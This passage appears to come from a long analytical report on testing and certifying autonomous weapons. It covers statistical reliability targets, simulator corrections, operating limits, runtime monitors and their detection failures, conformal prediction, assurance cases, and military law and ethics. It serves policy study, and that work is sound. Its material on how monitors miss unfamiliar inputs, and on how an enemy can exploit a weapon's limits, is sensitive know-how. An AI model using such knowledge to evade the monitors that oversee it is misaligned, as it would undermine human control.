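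Dividing the error probability is useful even without the rest of the method. When developers repeatedly fix and retest a system, a bad version can pass by luck, because each version gets its own 5% chance. If testers instead divide a single 5% among all versions, a claim of 99% reliability requires 368 trials without a failure for the first version, 477 for the second and 546 for the third, rather than 299 for each. The chance of ever approving a version that is less than 99% reliable then stays below 5%, however many versions the developers submit.

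### From software tests to field exercises

Some tests fall between a pure simulation and a live trial because only part of the system is real. Engineers usually start with the cheapest tests and work up to the more expensive ones.

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | The robot's program | Wrong decisions, across very many encounters |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The robot's computer and perhaps its sensors or motors, on a bench | Delays, overheating, faulty connections |
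| Mixed live and virtual | The whole robot on real ground, with some virtual objects | Errors in movement and sensing |
| Field exercise | Robot, ground, soldiers and surrogate targets | Problems that appear only when everything works together |

Suppose the recognition program takes 40 milliseconds to process an image on a developer's computer and 200 on the robot's own. A robot moving at 10 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres during the shorter delay and two metres during the longer one. A software-only test can miss this difference, but a hardware-in-the-loop test, which feeds simulated images to the robot's actual computer, would show it.

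Running the same encounter at two neighbouring levels helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If the robot passes in software and fails on the bench, they can check the computer and its connections before the camera. In the model-car experiments, such comparisons showed that the depth-sensor program failed because the simulated readings were too clean.

Testers can also apply the paired correction at every level:

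software-only rate + average (bench − software) + average (live − bench).

For example, 100,000 software-only encounters might give a miss rate of 8%. If 1,000 bench encounters raise it by two percentage points and 100 live trials raise it by another three, the estimate is 13%. This saves money when neighbouring levels agree closely, because the expensive tests only need to measure small differences. Luo and colleagues tried one such step with two driving simulations, a simpler one in which other vehicles followed fixed paths and a more demanding one in which they reacted. For one measure, 350 paired runs gave the same precision as 715 runs of the more demanding simulation alone.

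Mixed tests, which combine real and simulated components, can't correct for flaws in components they share with the pure simulation. If the same digital tank appears in both, any flaw in it affects both results and cancels out when testers subtract one from the other. Testers can find that the simulated camera is too sharp this way, but not that the digital tank's tracks are too shiny.

### Four robots at Fort Knox

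On 15 October 2026, four ground robots that DARPA had developed in its RACER program searched for simulated enemy forces at Fort Knox, Kentucky. DARPA says the program aims to produce software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without satellite navigation or mapped routes.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an exercise in which satellite images guided one robot up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more robots moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. DARPA's account of the exercise, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, describes the robots as working "as a team". A human operator had to approve any attack, so the four robots were not an autonomous weapon in the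 sense used here.

The exercise showed that the satellite images, driving software, target detection and operator's controls could work together at least once. This is useful because connections between separately developed parts often fail, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt shows only that reliability is at least 5%, and ten successes in ten attempts would show that it is at least 74%. The four robots in the exercise don't count as four independent trials, since they shared the same ground, weather and mission.

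Army Technology reports that in an earlier RACER experiment, vehicles made over 40 autonomous runs of two miles each on six desert courses. If 40 independent runs had all gone without a failure, they would have supported a reliability of about 93% per run. But runs on the same course aren't fully independent. These runs also tested driving, so they don't show whether a robot can tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

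Testers also could not use the Fort Knox exercise alone to correct a simulator. Comparing the exercise with a simulated copy would give them one difference between simulation and reality, but they could not tell from it how much that difference varies between runs.

DARPA's deputy program manager told Campbell and Slayton that the team wanted to discover "potential operational value and relevant technical challenges", which a single exercise can do. The team was not trying to measure a failure rate. It chose Fort Knox partly because the terrain there can stand in for Europe's. Finding out how well it does so for the robots' sensors would take trials in Europe.

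### Conditions the range cannot reproduce

The paired correction removes the simulator's average error only for conditions that testers sample live. If 80% of the robot's encounters will happen in ordinary conditions and 20% in burning streets, but the range can reproduce only ordinary conditions, the correction won't remove the simulator's average error for burning streets.

| | Ordinary conditions | Burning streets | All encounters |
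|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Targets missed in simulation | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Targets missed in reality | 8% | 40% | 14.4% |

In live trials on the range, the robot's miss rate is three percentage points higher than in simulation. Testers who add this difference to the overall simulated miss rate get 9%, but the true rate is 14.4%. Running ten times as many trials on the range would make them more confident in the 9% estimate without correcting it.

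The simulator's results may be too high in one place and too low in another, as they were for the model car's camera network. A correction measured in one place can therefore make the estimate for another worse.

Testers have to choose the live trials at random from the full set of situations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robots that handle objects, draws all the situations first and then picks some of them at random for real trials. On a military range, the random selection will sometimes include a burning street. If testers replace it with a situation the range can provide, the sample is no longer random.

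Even laboratories have trouble meeting this condition. Badithela and colleagues used 120 toy objects to represent everything the arm might have to pick up, but took most of the additional digital objects from a different collection. They removed digital objects that had no counterpart among the real ones. Luo and colleagues note that developers tend to over-represent interesting or dangerous situations in their data compared with actual use, which also violates the condition.

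Testers may have good reasons not to choose live trials at random, such as wanting to run more of them where they trust the simulator least. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six ways of choosing a robot's next trial, with a limit of 100 trials that vary in camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Testers can correct for uneven selection by weighting the results, as in importance sampling, but they can't correct for situations they had no chance of picking.

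Surrogate targets cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the range uses one of the army's own retired tanks in place of an enemy tank, the paired live and simulated trials show how well the simulator reproduces the retired tank. The simulator's copy of the enemy's newest vehicle could be much less accurate, and no trial on the range would reveal that.

The testers can still report the two conditions separately. They have a corrected miss rate of 8% for ordinary conditions. For burning streets, they have only the simulator's estimate of 10%, which they have not checked with live trials.

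## Limiting and monitoring the weapon in use

If an army can't find out how the search robot performs in burning streets, it can keep the robot out of them. The army then needs a failure rate only for the situations in which it lets the robot fire. It gives up some targets by doing this, and it needs a way to ensure the robot stays within the limits.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend the same trade for AI agents that help commanders plan and coordinate operations. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these can't support broad claims about how such a system behaves. If the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as how a system behaves in a single role under stated conditions. These agents aren't weapons, but weapon testers can narrow their claims in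 the same way.

### What limits do to the estimate

Suppose testers have covered some conditions better than others. The figures are invented.

| Conditions | Share of encounters in the war | Share of those encounters unlike anything tested |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear, daylight | 50% | 2% |
| Open ground, clear, night | 25% | 8% |
| Open ground, smoke or fog | 15% | 20% |
| Towns | 10% | 20% |

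Over the whole war, 8% of encounters are unlike anything tested, so testers can't guarantee a reliability above 92%. The army can raise that limit to 98% without more trials by letting the robot fire only on open ground in clear daylight, where 2% of encounters are unlike anything tested.

Limiting where the robot operates also changes what it encounters. On open ground there are few civilian vehicles, and the army can photograph the area beforehand and run trials on similar terrain. A short mission leaves less time for refugees to arrive or the weather to change after the last reconnaissance. Limiting the type of target helps less than one might expect. If the robot may attack only tanks, the army doesn't need evidence about how well it finds enemy lorries, but the robot might still attack lorries by mistake.

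The army can also cap the number of attacks. A robot that carries two missiles can make at most two wrongful engagements per mission, even if its estimated failure rate is badly wrong.

Limits on where and when a weapon can fire are easier to enforce than limits on target type. A satellite receiver can block firing outside a set area, and a clock or light sensor can block it after sunset. But only the recognition software can identify a vehicle as a tank, so a limit on target type relies on the same software whose mistakes made the limit necessary.

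Richard and colleagues point out that car makers can define an operating envelope by weather, road class and speed, whereas contested military conditions are hard to describe that way. Even a civilian envelope can be hard to apply. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a program that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used fell within the limits they adopted for the aircraft's position and angle. The envelope also required clear daylight, which the researchers couldn't check because the images came with no record of the weather.

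### A runtime monitor, step by step

A runtime monitor checks the system during use and stops or restricts it when set limits are crossed. The Department of Defense describes a "wrapper" of predictable software that surrounds the autonomous system and has the authority to take over and bring it to a safe state. Dario and colleagues use three monitors in sequence, and the search robot could do the same.

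The monitor first checks the operating conditions. For the aircraft, it compares position and attitude with fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. For the robot, it would compare position, time and light level with the limits of the mission.

Next, the monitor checks whether the image is unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in every training image. They set a normal range for each property, leaving out the most extreme values. The monitor flags a new image if any of the four properties falls outside its range. An image with thick smoke would probably fail this check because smoke hides edges, but an image of a strange farm vehicle in good light would probably pass.

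The last check comes after the recognition program has processed the image. The researchers recorded the values in the network's final layer for correct detections during training, sorted them into groups and noted the range of each group. Values outside all these ranges suggest an error. A monitor can also look for inconsistency over time, such as when the program labels a vehicle a tank in one frame and a tractor in the next.

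If any check fails, the robot holds fire. It might then move for a better view, send the picture to an operator if the radio link works, or withdraw if the problem persists. Holding fire is easy for a ground robot that nobody is attacking, but a missile in flight can't stop and wait, so its designers have to plan for it to crash somewhere harmless.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor and the sensor it checks can fail from the same cause. If both rely on one camera, mud on the lens can make both fail. Bloomfield and colleagues also advise keeping machine learning out of the monitor, since engineers need more confidence in the monitor than in the component it checks. This is sound advice for monitors that enforce geographic boundaries and time limits, but simple rules are unlikely to detect that a tractor is unfamiliar to the recogniser. Monitors that might detect this learn what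 is normal from examples, and their data can have the same gaps as the recogniser's.

### Where the monitor's success rate comes from

On open ground in daylight, 2% of the robot's encounters are unlike anything tested. If the monitor stops the robot in 90% of these, the share left unguarded falls to 0.2%. In general, if w is the untested share and d is the proportion of untested situations in which the monitor stops the robot, then

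p(wrongful engagement) ≤ (1 − w) × p(tested) + w × (1 − d),

where p(tested) is the rate of wrongful engagements in tested situations. The formula doesn't work for missed targets, because a tank that the monitor stops the robot from attacking is a missed target.

Measuring the 90% takes few tests. If the monitor catches 29 unfamiliar inputs out of 29, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of inputs like those. But they had to think of the 29 inputs and obtain them, and they could have tested the robot on the same inputs. The 2% consists of situations that they didn't think of or couldn't stage, so the representativeness error that affected the robot's tests now affects the monitor's.

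Research on these detectors has the same limitation. According to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), researchers choose one collection of images as familiar and others as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar images include easy "far" cases, such as handwritten digits and close-ups of textures, and harder "near" cases, which resemble the familiar images but show things the program never learned. A detector that can separate street scenes from handwritten digits may still fail to flag a combine harvester that the program has mistaken for a tank. Dario and colleagues also chose their own test conditions, though sensibly. They tested their monitors on runway pictures altered in five ways, including fog, blur and noise, each at three strengths.

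Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is a more basic problem than the choice of test images. Many detectors flag an input when the recogniser has low confidence about which of its known labels to apply. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because it never had to learn what distinguishes cats and dogs from other things. It may also have low confidence about an ordinary cat in poor light.

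In tests on 14 image-recognition networks, detectors of this kind were set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a robot's monitor did as badly, the unguarded share would be 1.2% of encounters, six times the 0.2% in the example. The monitor would also stop the robot in 5% of familiar situations. On a mission with 50 tanks to attack, it would prevent the robot from attacking two or three of them. If every stop ended the mission, the robot would have less than a 1% chance of getting past 100 familiar vehicles.

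Detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from those seen in training also have trouble spotting unfamiliar objects. When researchers showed dogs to a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and lorries, a standard detector gave a dog a higher novelty score than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding an "anything else" label helped only when the unfamiliar objects a network later met resembled its training examples for that label. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers under the extra label. It rejected bottles and cans but struggled with hamsters and mice, which were closer to the objects it was trained to recognise. Training a network to give low-confidence answers on a wide range of odd images improved detection on most tests, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar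 images by more than 10%. Larger networks did better, though even the largest still had considerable error.

These are photographs from general collections, and a monitor for a few well-chosen conditions could do much better. Darkness and dense fog, for example, are easy to detect. Even a monitor that catches 40% of unfamiliar situations prevents some wrongful engagements. Overhead imagery is closer to military use, but there is little evidence from it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that the problem has received relatively little attention in remote sensing.

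A recogniser that adapts to new conditions must still detect unfamiliar objects. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four methods that update a network as it works. The methods had trouble staying accurate on known objects while rejecting unknown ones. They also failed to filter out all the unknown objects before updating, so a robot using such a method could adapt to vehicles it should have ignored.

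### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the recogniser's single answer with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

Testers collect n labelled images that the recogniser didn't train on. For each image they calculate a strangeness score, for instance 1 minus the recogniser's score for the correct label, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To accept an error rate of α, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and an error rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. When the robot meets a new vehicle, the set includes every label whose strangeness is no higher than the threshold.

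The guarantee depends on the new image being exchangeable with the 999 others, which means that any order of the 1,000 images was equally likely. The new image's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it ranks among the lowest 990 at least 99% of the time. This gives

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The robot could be allowed to fire only when the set contains "armoured vehicle" and nothing else. It would then mistake another kind of vehicle for an armoured one and attack it in at most 1% of encounters. This limit holds however poor the recogniser is. A poor recogniser produces large sets, so the robot would seldom fire.

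But the 1% is an average over all vehicles. If 1 vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, the robot could attack every ambulance and still meet the guarantee. Testers can calibrate each vehicle type separately, but they need at least 99 pictures of ambulances to guarantee a 1% error rate for ambulances and 9,999 to guarantee 1 in 10,000, so the method still requires large samples to guarantee that failures are rare.

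The guarantee also fails when the weapon is used in conditions that differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose the prediction sets omit the correct label for 0.5% of vehicles in clear air and 10.5% in smoke. If 5% of the calibration images contain smoke, the overall error is 1%, as guaranteed. If 40% of encounters take place in smoke, the overall error rises to 4.5%.

Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble conditions of use, but they have to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four programs that screen text for harmful content. For three of them, the weighting failed without warning. In a test on a shift over time, compressing the data to 32 numbers per text raised the share of correct sets by 33 percentage points for one program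 and 20.5 for another. Camera images also take many numbers to describe, so the weighting could fail without warning for a weapon's testers too.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets a written specification in every state it can reach. Suppose the robot's firing lock has five yes-or-no inputs: whether the robot is inside the permitted area, whether the mission clock is still running, whether the monitor has raised an alarm, whether the weapon is armed and whether the recogniser has requested fire. The robot is outside the area in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, and a computer can check that the lock never releases the weapon in any of those 16. It can also examine sequences of events, such as the robot leaving the area after the lock has checked its position but before the weapon fires.

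A proof of this kind can justify strong prior confidence in the lock. But it applies to a model of the lock, and the model includes assumptions, for example that the position reading is accurate to ten metres. If an enemy sends false satellite signals, the lock will still follow its proved rules, but it will apply them to the wrong location.

Engineers can also prove some things about a recogniser, such as that its answer for a given picture stays the same under any small change in brightness. If that answer is wrong, it stays wrong under those changes too. They can't prove that the recogniser has identified a target correctly, because they would need a mathematical description of how every armoured vehicle looks to the camera. Nobody can write one, which is why the robot has to learn from examples. The Department of Defense also cautions that formal verification may not suit complex interactions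 with the physical world, and that it can be very expensive for large systems.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Bloomfield and colleagues break the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Part of the case for the search robot on open ground in daylight might look like this:

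| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fires only within its limits | Proof of the firing lock, trials of its sensors | False satellite signals |
| It attacks at most 1 in 1,000 non-targets in tested conditions | 2,995 live trials without a failure | Trials that reused the same few vehicles |
| At most 2% of encounters are unlike the tests | Logs of earlier operations, reconnaissance | An enemy who changes tactics |
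| The monitor stops the robot in 90% of those | Trials with unfamiliar vehicles | Testers chose the vehicles |

If the claims all hold, wrongful engagements occur in at most 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 3 in 1,000 encounters. Two-thirds of that total comes from the last two rows, which have the weakest evidence. If the monitor stops the robot in only 40% of untested situations, the limit rises to about 13 in 1,000. An army with money for more work should therefore find out which situations make up the untested 2% before it buys another 3,000 trials in familiar conditions.

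If testers allow a 5% chance of error in each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that combining such doubts into one figure is still a research problem, and that assessors often have to use judgement instead.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for the agents they studied, because a sound test result may not apply to the fielded system. Where evidence is missing, they would attach an expiry condition to the approval and make a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly calls for updating both the operating envelope and the safety evidence when the data shift.

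### Fielding in stages

The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications during training. An army might first let a robot search and report while a crew decides what to attack. The army could later let the robot fire in an area without civilians, and relax the limits as evidence accumulates.

The reporting stage is especially useful for the estimate because the encounters come from the war itself, so testers no longer have to guess how often smoke or ambulances occur there. If the crew checks 3,000 non-targets and finds none that the robot would have attacked, the army can claim that the robot would attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 non-targets in that place and period, provided the encounters are independent. But the enemy has less reason to fool a robot that only reports, so the rate may rise once it starts firing.

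The department also expects testing to continue after fielding, partly because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear earlier. It recommends constant monitoring and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. Testers can plot failures over time to see whether the system is improving, but the department warns that most models used for these plots ignore changes in the environment. Failures might become rarer because the software improved or because the enemy moved to terrain that is easier for the system.

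### Kwik's iterative assessment

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) proposes a way for armies to learn from failures that no test revealed. In its main hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the local clothing confuses the software, but only from one angle. Testers had included typical local clothing but had not tested it from that angle. Several platoons see similar incidents, and each could easily mistake its own for a freak accident.

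Pooling reports makes repeated errors easier to spot. Suppose the drones wrongly attack 1 in 1,000 civilians they encounter, and each of ten platoons' drones encounters 300. A single platoon has only about a 4% chance of seeing two or more such attacks, while someone who receives all ten platoons' reports has about an 80% chance of learning of at least two. Kwik therefore wants reports to pass between units as well as up to headquarters, and suggests that weapons log their inputs and outputs for later analysis, as an aircraft's flight recorder does.

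Commanders then have to act before anyone knows the cause. Kwik would accept grounding the drones, using them only after reconnaissance has found no local civilians, or keeping them for defence where no civilians are present. He would not accept merely checking that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports show that local civilians are at risk but don't establish that clothing is the reason.

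Kwik would also reopen the weapon's legal approval. Under Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially. In the drone example, none of these has changed, and the army has only learned of a fault that was there from the start. Kwik would treat every approval as provisional and revise it after discoveries like this one, perhaps by barring the drones from regions where the clothing is common. Since a review could take longer than the month in the example, he relies on commanders to act in the meantime.

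The proposal aims to stop the same failure from happening again. Kwik acknowledges that it doesn't prevent the first deaths, and that it takes staff, communications and surveillance aircraft that commanders may want for other purposes.

### What combat records leave out

All of this depends on someone noticing the failures. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after attacks were often slow, under-resourced and incomplete. Most were about whether the attack had achieved its military purpose, and few covered harm to civilians.

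Suppose the robot makes 3,000 attacks and the army learns of no wrongful ones. If the army would have learned of every wrongful attack, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were wrongful. If it would have learned of only 30% of them, it can claim only that fewer than 1 in 300 were. The army seldom knows whether the figure is 30% or 80%, because finding out would require a separate investigation of a sample of attacks.

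The robot's own log is an unreliable record of its errors. If the robot mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the log records an attack on an armoured vehicle. Investigators may be unable to check that entry because fire has destroyed the evidence or the wreck is behind enemy lines. Missed targets are even harder to count, because the log has no entry for a tank that the robot never noticed. Developers who retrain the robot on unverified records could teach it to repeat its mistakes, and could then count those mistakes as successes.

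Investigators can reduce these errors by checking a random sample of attacks using other sensors, witness accounts or site visits. The sample has to include attacks that looked successful. If they investigate only after complaints, they will learn most about places where people can complain.

### Whether a tightly limited weapon is worth having

Armies want autonomous weapons partly for places that crews and radio links can't reach, where it is hardest to predict conditions or check results. Limiting the search robot to open ground in clear daylight already excludes half of its encounters. An enemy who learns of the limits can avoid the robot by waiting for dusk or parking in a village. The enemy can also make a vehicle look strange enough that the monitor stops the robot from firing. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor that intervenes too readily can make a system less effective.

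This objection is serious for a robot meant to search varied terrain, but much less so for a weapon with a narrow task. Kwik notes that some environments, such as underwater, are naturally less cluttered. The tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles that the British inquiry wanted would probably have done little to weaken Patriot's defence, because the missiles it had to stop in Iraq were ballistic. Even the search robot has some value within its limits if it forces the enemy off open ground by day.

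Testers can quantify the trade-off in loosening the limits. If the army also lets the robot fire on clear nights, it can use the robot in 75% of encounters instead of 50%, but the untested share of those encounters rises from 2% to 4%. Night trials before the change could reduce that share, at least for the kinds of night that the test range can provide.

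## Whether an estimate is enough to field a weapon

Suppose the search robot's assurance case holds up, and testers report at most 3 wrongful engagements in 1,000 encounters on open ground in daylight. An official still has to decide whether to field the robot. Directive 3000.09, the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, and the principles that states have agreed at the United Nations don't set a permitted failure rate.

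### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains guidelines for minimising the probability and consequences of failures. A tester can't tell from these guidelines when the failure rate is low enough to stop testing. Whether a rate passes might depend on whether anyone knows how to lower it, so 1 in 100 could be accepted for one weapon and 1 in 100,000 rejected for another. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023.

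Senior officials use their judgement to decide whether an estimate is enough to field a weapon. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days.

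Outsiders can't see what evidence has satisfied these officials. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since demanded annual reports on approvals. Some weapons may also avoid the review because of how the Pentagon classifies them. According to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine tells soldiers to use them that way.

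In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Regular revision could let the Pentagon add stricter evidence requirements as test methods improve. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, feared that a revision might instead compress testing, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it did. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he feared harm to American and allied troops.

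Members of Congress have proposed more detailed rules, but they use similar wording. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require tests against adaptive adversaries and among realistic civilian activity. A weapon would have to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", but the testing provisions set no maximum failure rate. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill uses the same phrase. Both proposals would create a central record of failures, which would at least help testers estimate a weapon's failure rate after it is fielded.

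International law also leaves the standard open. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't specify a method, and only a handful of states are known to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol but does review its weapons.

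Because the robot's failure rate depends on where it is, reviewers could use the words "some or all" to approve it for open ground and forbid its use in the town, where more than half of its attacks would be wrongful. They would still need a standard for each place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a person had a reasonable belief that a target was lawful, and some armies require reasonable certainty. There is no agreed way to turn either phrase into a failure rate. Some weapons lawyers would hold a machine to at least the standard of a trained operator, while others would set the threshold according to the consequences of a failure.

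Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019, they adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply and call for risk assessments during design and testing. The principles don't set an acceptable failure rate or a method for proving that a weapon meets one. In 2023, the treaty's member states asked their expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement for a conference in 2026. The group must do this by consensus, so any state could block a strict rule.

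Britain comes closer to prescribing how to show that a weapon is reliable. It reviews new weapons under Article 36, and the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable. British defence standards also call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Developers must then write down their assumptions, such as how often the robot will encounter smoke, but the safety case requirement doesn't set a maximum acceptable number of wrongful engagements.

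A numerical rule would also have to specify the unit of measurement, the operational profile, the confidence level and how many attempts a developer gets to meet it. Even then, a single rule would not suit both a missile that attacks warships on the open sea and a robot that searches for tanks near a village. These difficulties are good reasons to set a separate threshold for each weapon, but weaker reasons to set none, since civil aviation sets thresholds for very different aircraft parts.

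### Failures that nobody can foresee

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those that target people, and restrict what kinds of target the rest could attack and where, when and on what scale they could be used. Human Rights Watch has gone further and called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

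Part of their case rests on the rule that soldiers must direct attacks at military targets. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will attack, it is hard to see how a commander could direct it at anything. The "known unknowns" that Holland Michel described would then be a legal problem as well as an engineering one.

Wood answers this in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* by pointing out that armies use trained assault dogs, which can be reliable even though their minds are opaque and they might always do something unexpected. He also distinguishes unpredictable weapons from weapons that misbehave predictably. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source may hit a civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed. He blames whoever fired it into an area with civilian transmitters.

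The dog example shows that a user can trust something without understanding how it works. But handlers have centuries of experience with dogs and can call one back, while the search robot acts alone and may have a weakness that nobody has encountered. Artillery is a better comparison for the critics to answer. Gunners can't predict where a single shell will land, yet they can lawfully fire it because they know how widely shells scatter around the aim point. That lets a commander keep civilians out of the danger area, whereas a recognition error can send the robot after an ambulance anywhere in its search area.

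The objection therefore depends on how much of the robot's work falls into situations that nobody has tested, and on what limits the damage in those situations. An army has a fairly good answer to the ICRC if it sends the robot into a fenced minefield with no civilians, but it has no answer if it can't put a credible upper bound on either the amount of untested work or the damage. This reasoning supports the ICRC's restrictions better than it supports a ban on every autonomous weapon.

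Many critics also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. If they are right, even a perfect reliability estimate wouldn't help decide whether to field weapons that target people, though it would still matter for weapons that attack only vehicles or missiles.

### A tolerated rate of failure

The philosophers Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), defend the use of some autonomous weapons. They compare these weapons to other engineered products, which designers build to a tolerance level. A bridge has to withstand a storm of a certain strength, and nobody calls the engineer a killer if a much stronger storm brings it down. They think regulators should set a tolerance level for weapons too, and that the morality of using a weapon depends on whether its use distributes risk fairly, particularly to civilians.

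A weapon must also be fair, and it can have an acceptable average failure rate while putting some groups at much greater risk than others. Suppose the tolerance level is 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilians encountered. The robot attacks 1 in 2,000 civilians in ordinary clothes, but 1 in 20 of those who wear a certain traditional coat. If 1% of civilians wear the coat, the overall rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so the robot passes even though people in the coat face a hundred times the risk of their neighbours.

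A regulator could require the robot to meet the limit for every group. Testers would then need 2,995 trials without a failure for each group, and they would have to think of the coat beforehand. Local clothing seen from one angle confused Kwik's drones, which shows how easily testers could overlook something like the coat.

The tolerance level also has to reflect how often the same person encounters the weapon. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year as roughly the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. Suppose a farmer drives past a robot once a day, and it wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent, his chance of being attacked within a year is about 31%. Keeping that chance to 1 in 10,000 would require an error rate of no more than about 1 in 3.65 million.

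Few people would apply peacetime limits in a war zone, where the farmer faces other dangers and a defending army may have urgent reasons to use the robot. The calculation still shows why "1 in 1,000" may sound acceptable to a tester but be intolerable to the farmer.

The bridge comparison is also limited because an enemy, unlike a storm, looks for weak points to exploit. Engineers can estimate the strength of a once-in-a-century storm from weather records. Anyone setting a tolerance level for a weapon would have to state which enemy tactics it covers, and someone would have to revise it when the enemy changed them.

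### The weapon and the people who use it

Wood argues that testers should ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task and a given user, rather than seek a general reliability figure. In his example, a rifle jams more often in a desert than in a laboratory, but a trained marine who clears sand from the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in the laboratory. For an autonomous weapon, the "user" includes the people who maintain, arm and launch it, and who respond when the enemy interferes.

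This is a useful correction to a single reliability percentage in a brochure, and it also allows for sensible uses of an otherwise poor weapon. Wood suggests that a fully autonomous system might clear an enemy trench if the army limited it strictly to that trench and a short period. Soldiers already shell trenches without checking each person in them, so the system might need little ability to tell targets apart.

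But a more specific claim requires more testing. If an army wants a separate figure for each combination of three crew training levels and three environments, showing 99.9% reliability in all nine takes almost 27,000 trials without a failure, compared with 2,995 for one combination. It could test fewer combinations and assume that the rest are similar, but it would then be relying again on the general figure that Wood distrusts.

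A crew also has less influence over an autonomous weapon than a marine has over a rifle, because the crew can't correct its decisions once the weapon has left.

Wood's account of misuse could let a manufacturer blame soldiers for almost any accident. He attributes the missile's attack on a civilian transmitter to inept users, which may be fair for a simple missile with well-known limits. It is harder to blame the Patriot crews of 2003, who were poorly trained for the conditions they met and whose computer misclassified a friendly jet. If misuse is predictable, testers should count the failures it causes. Wood's own argument supports this, because he treats the weapon and its users as one system.

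### Testing first and fielding slowly

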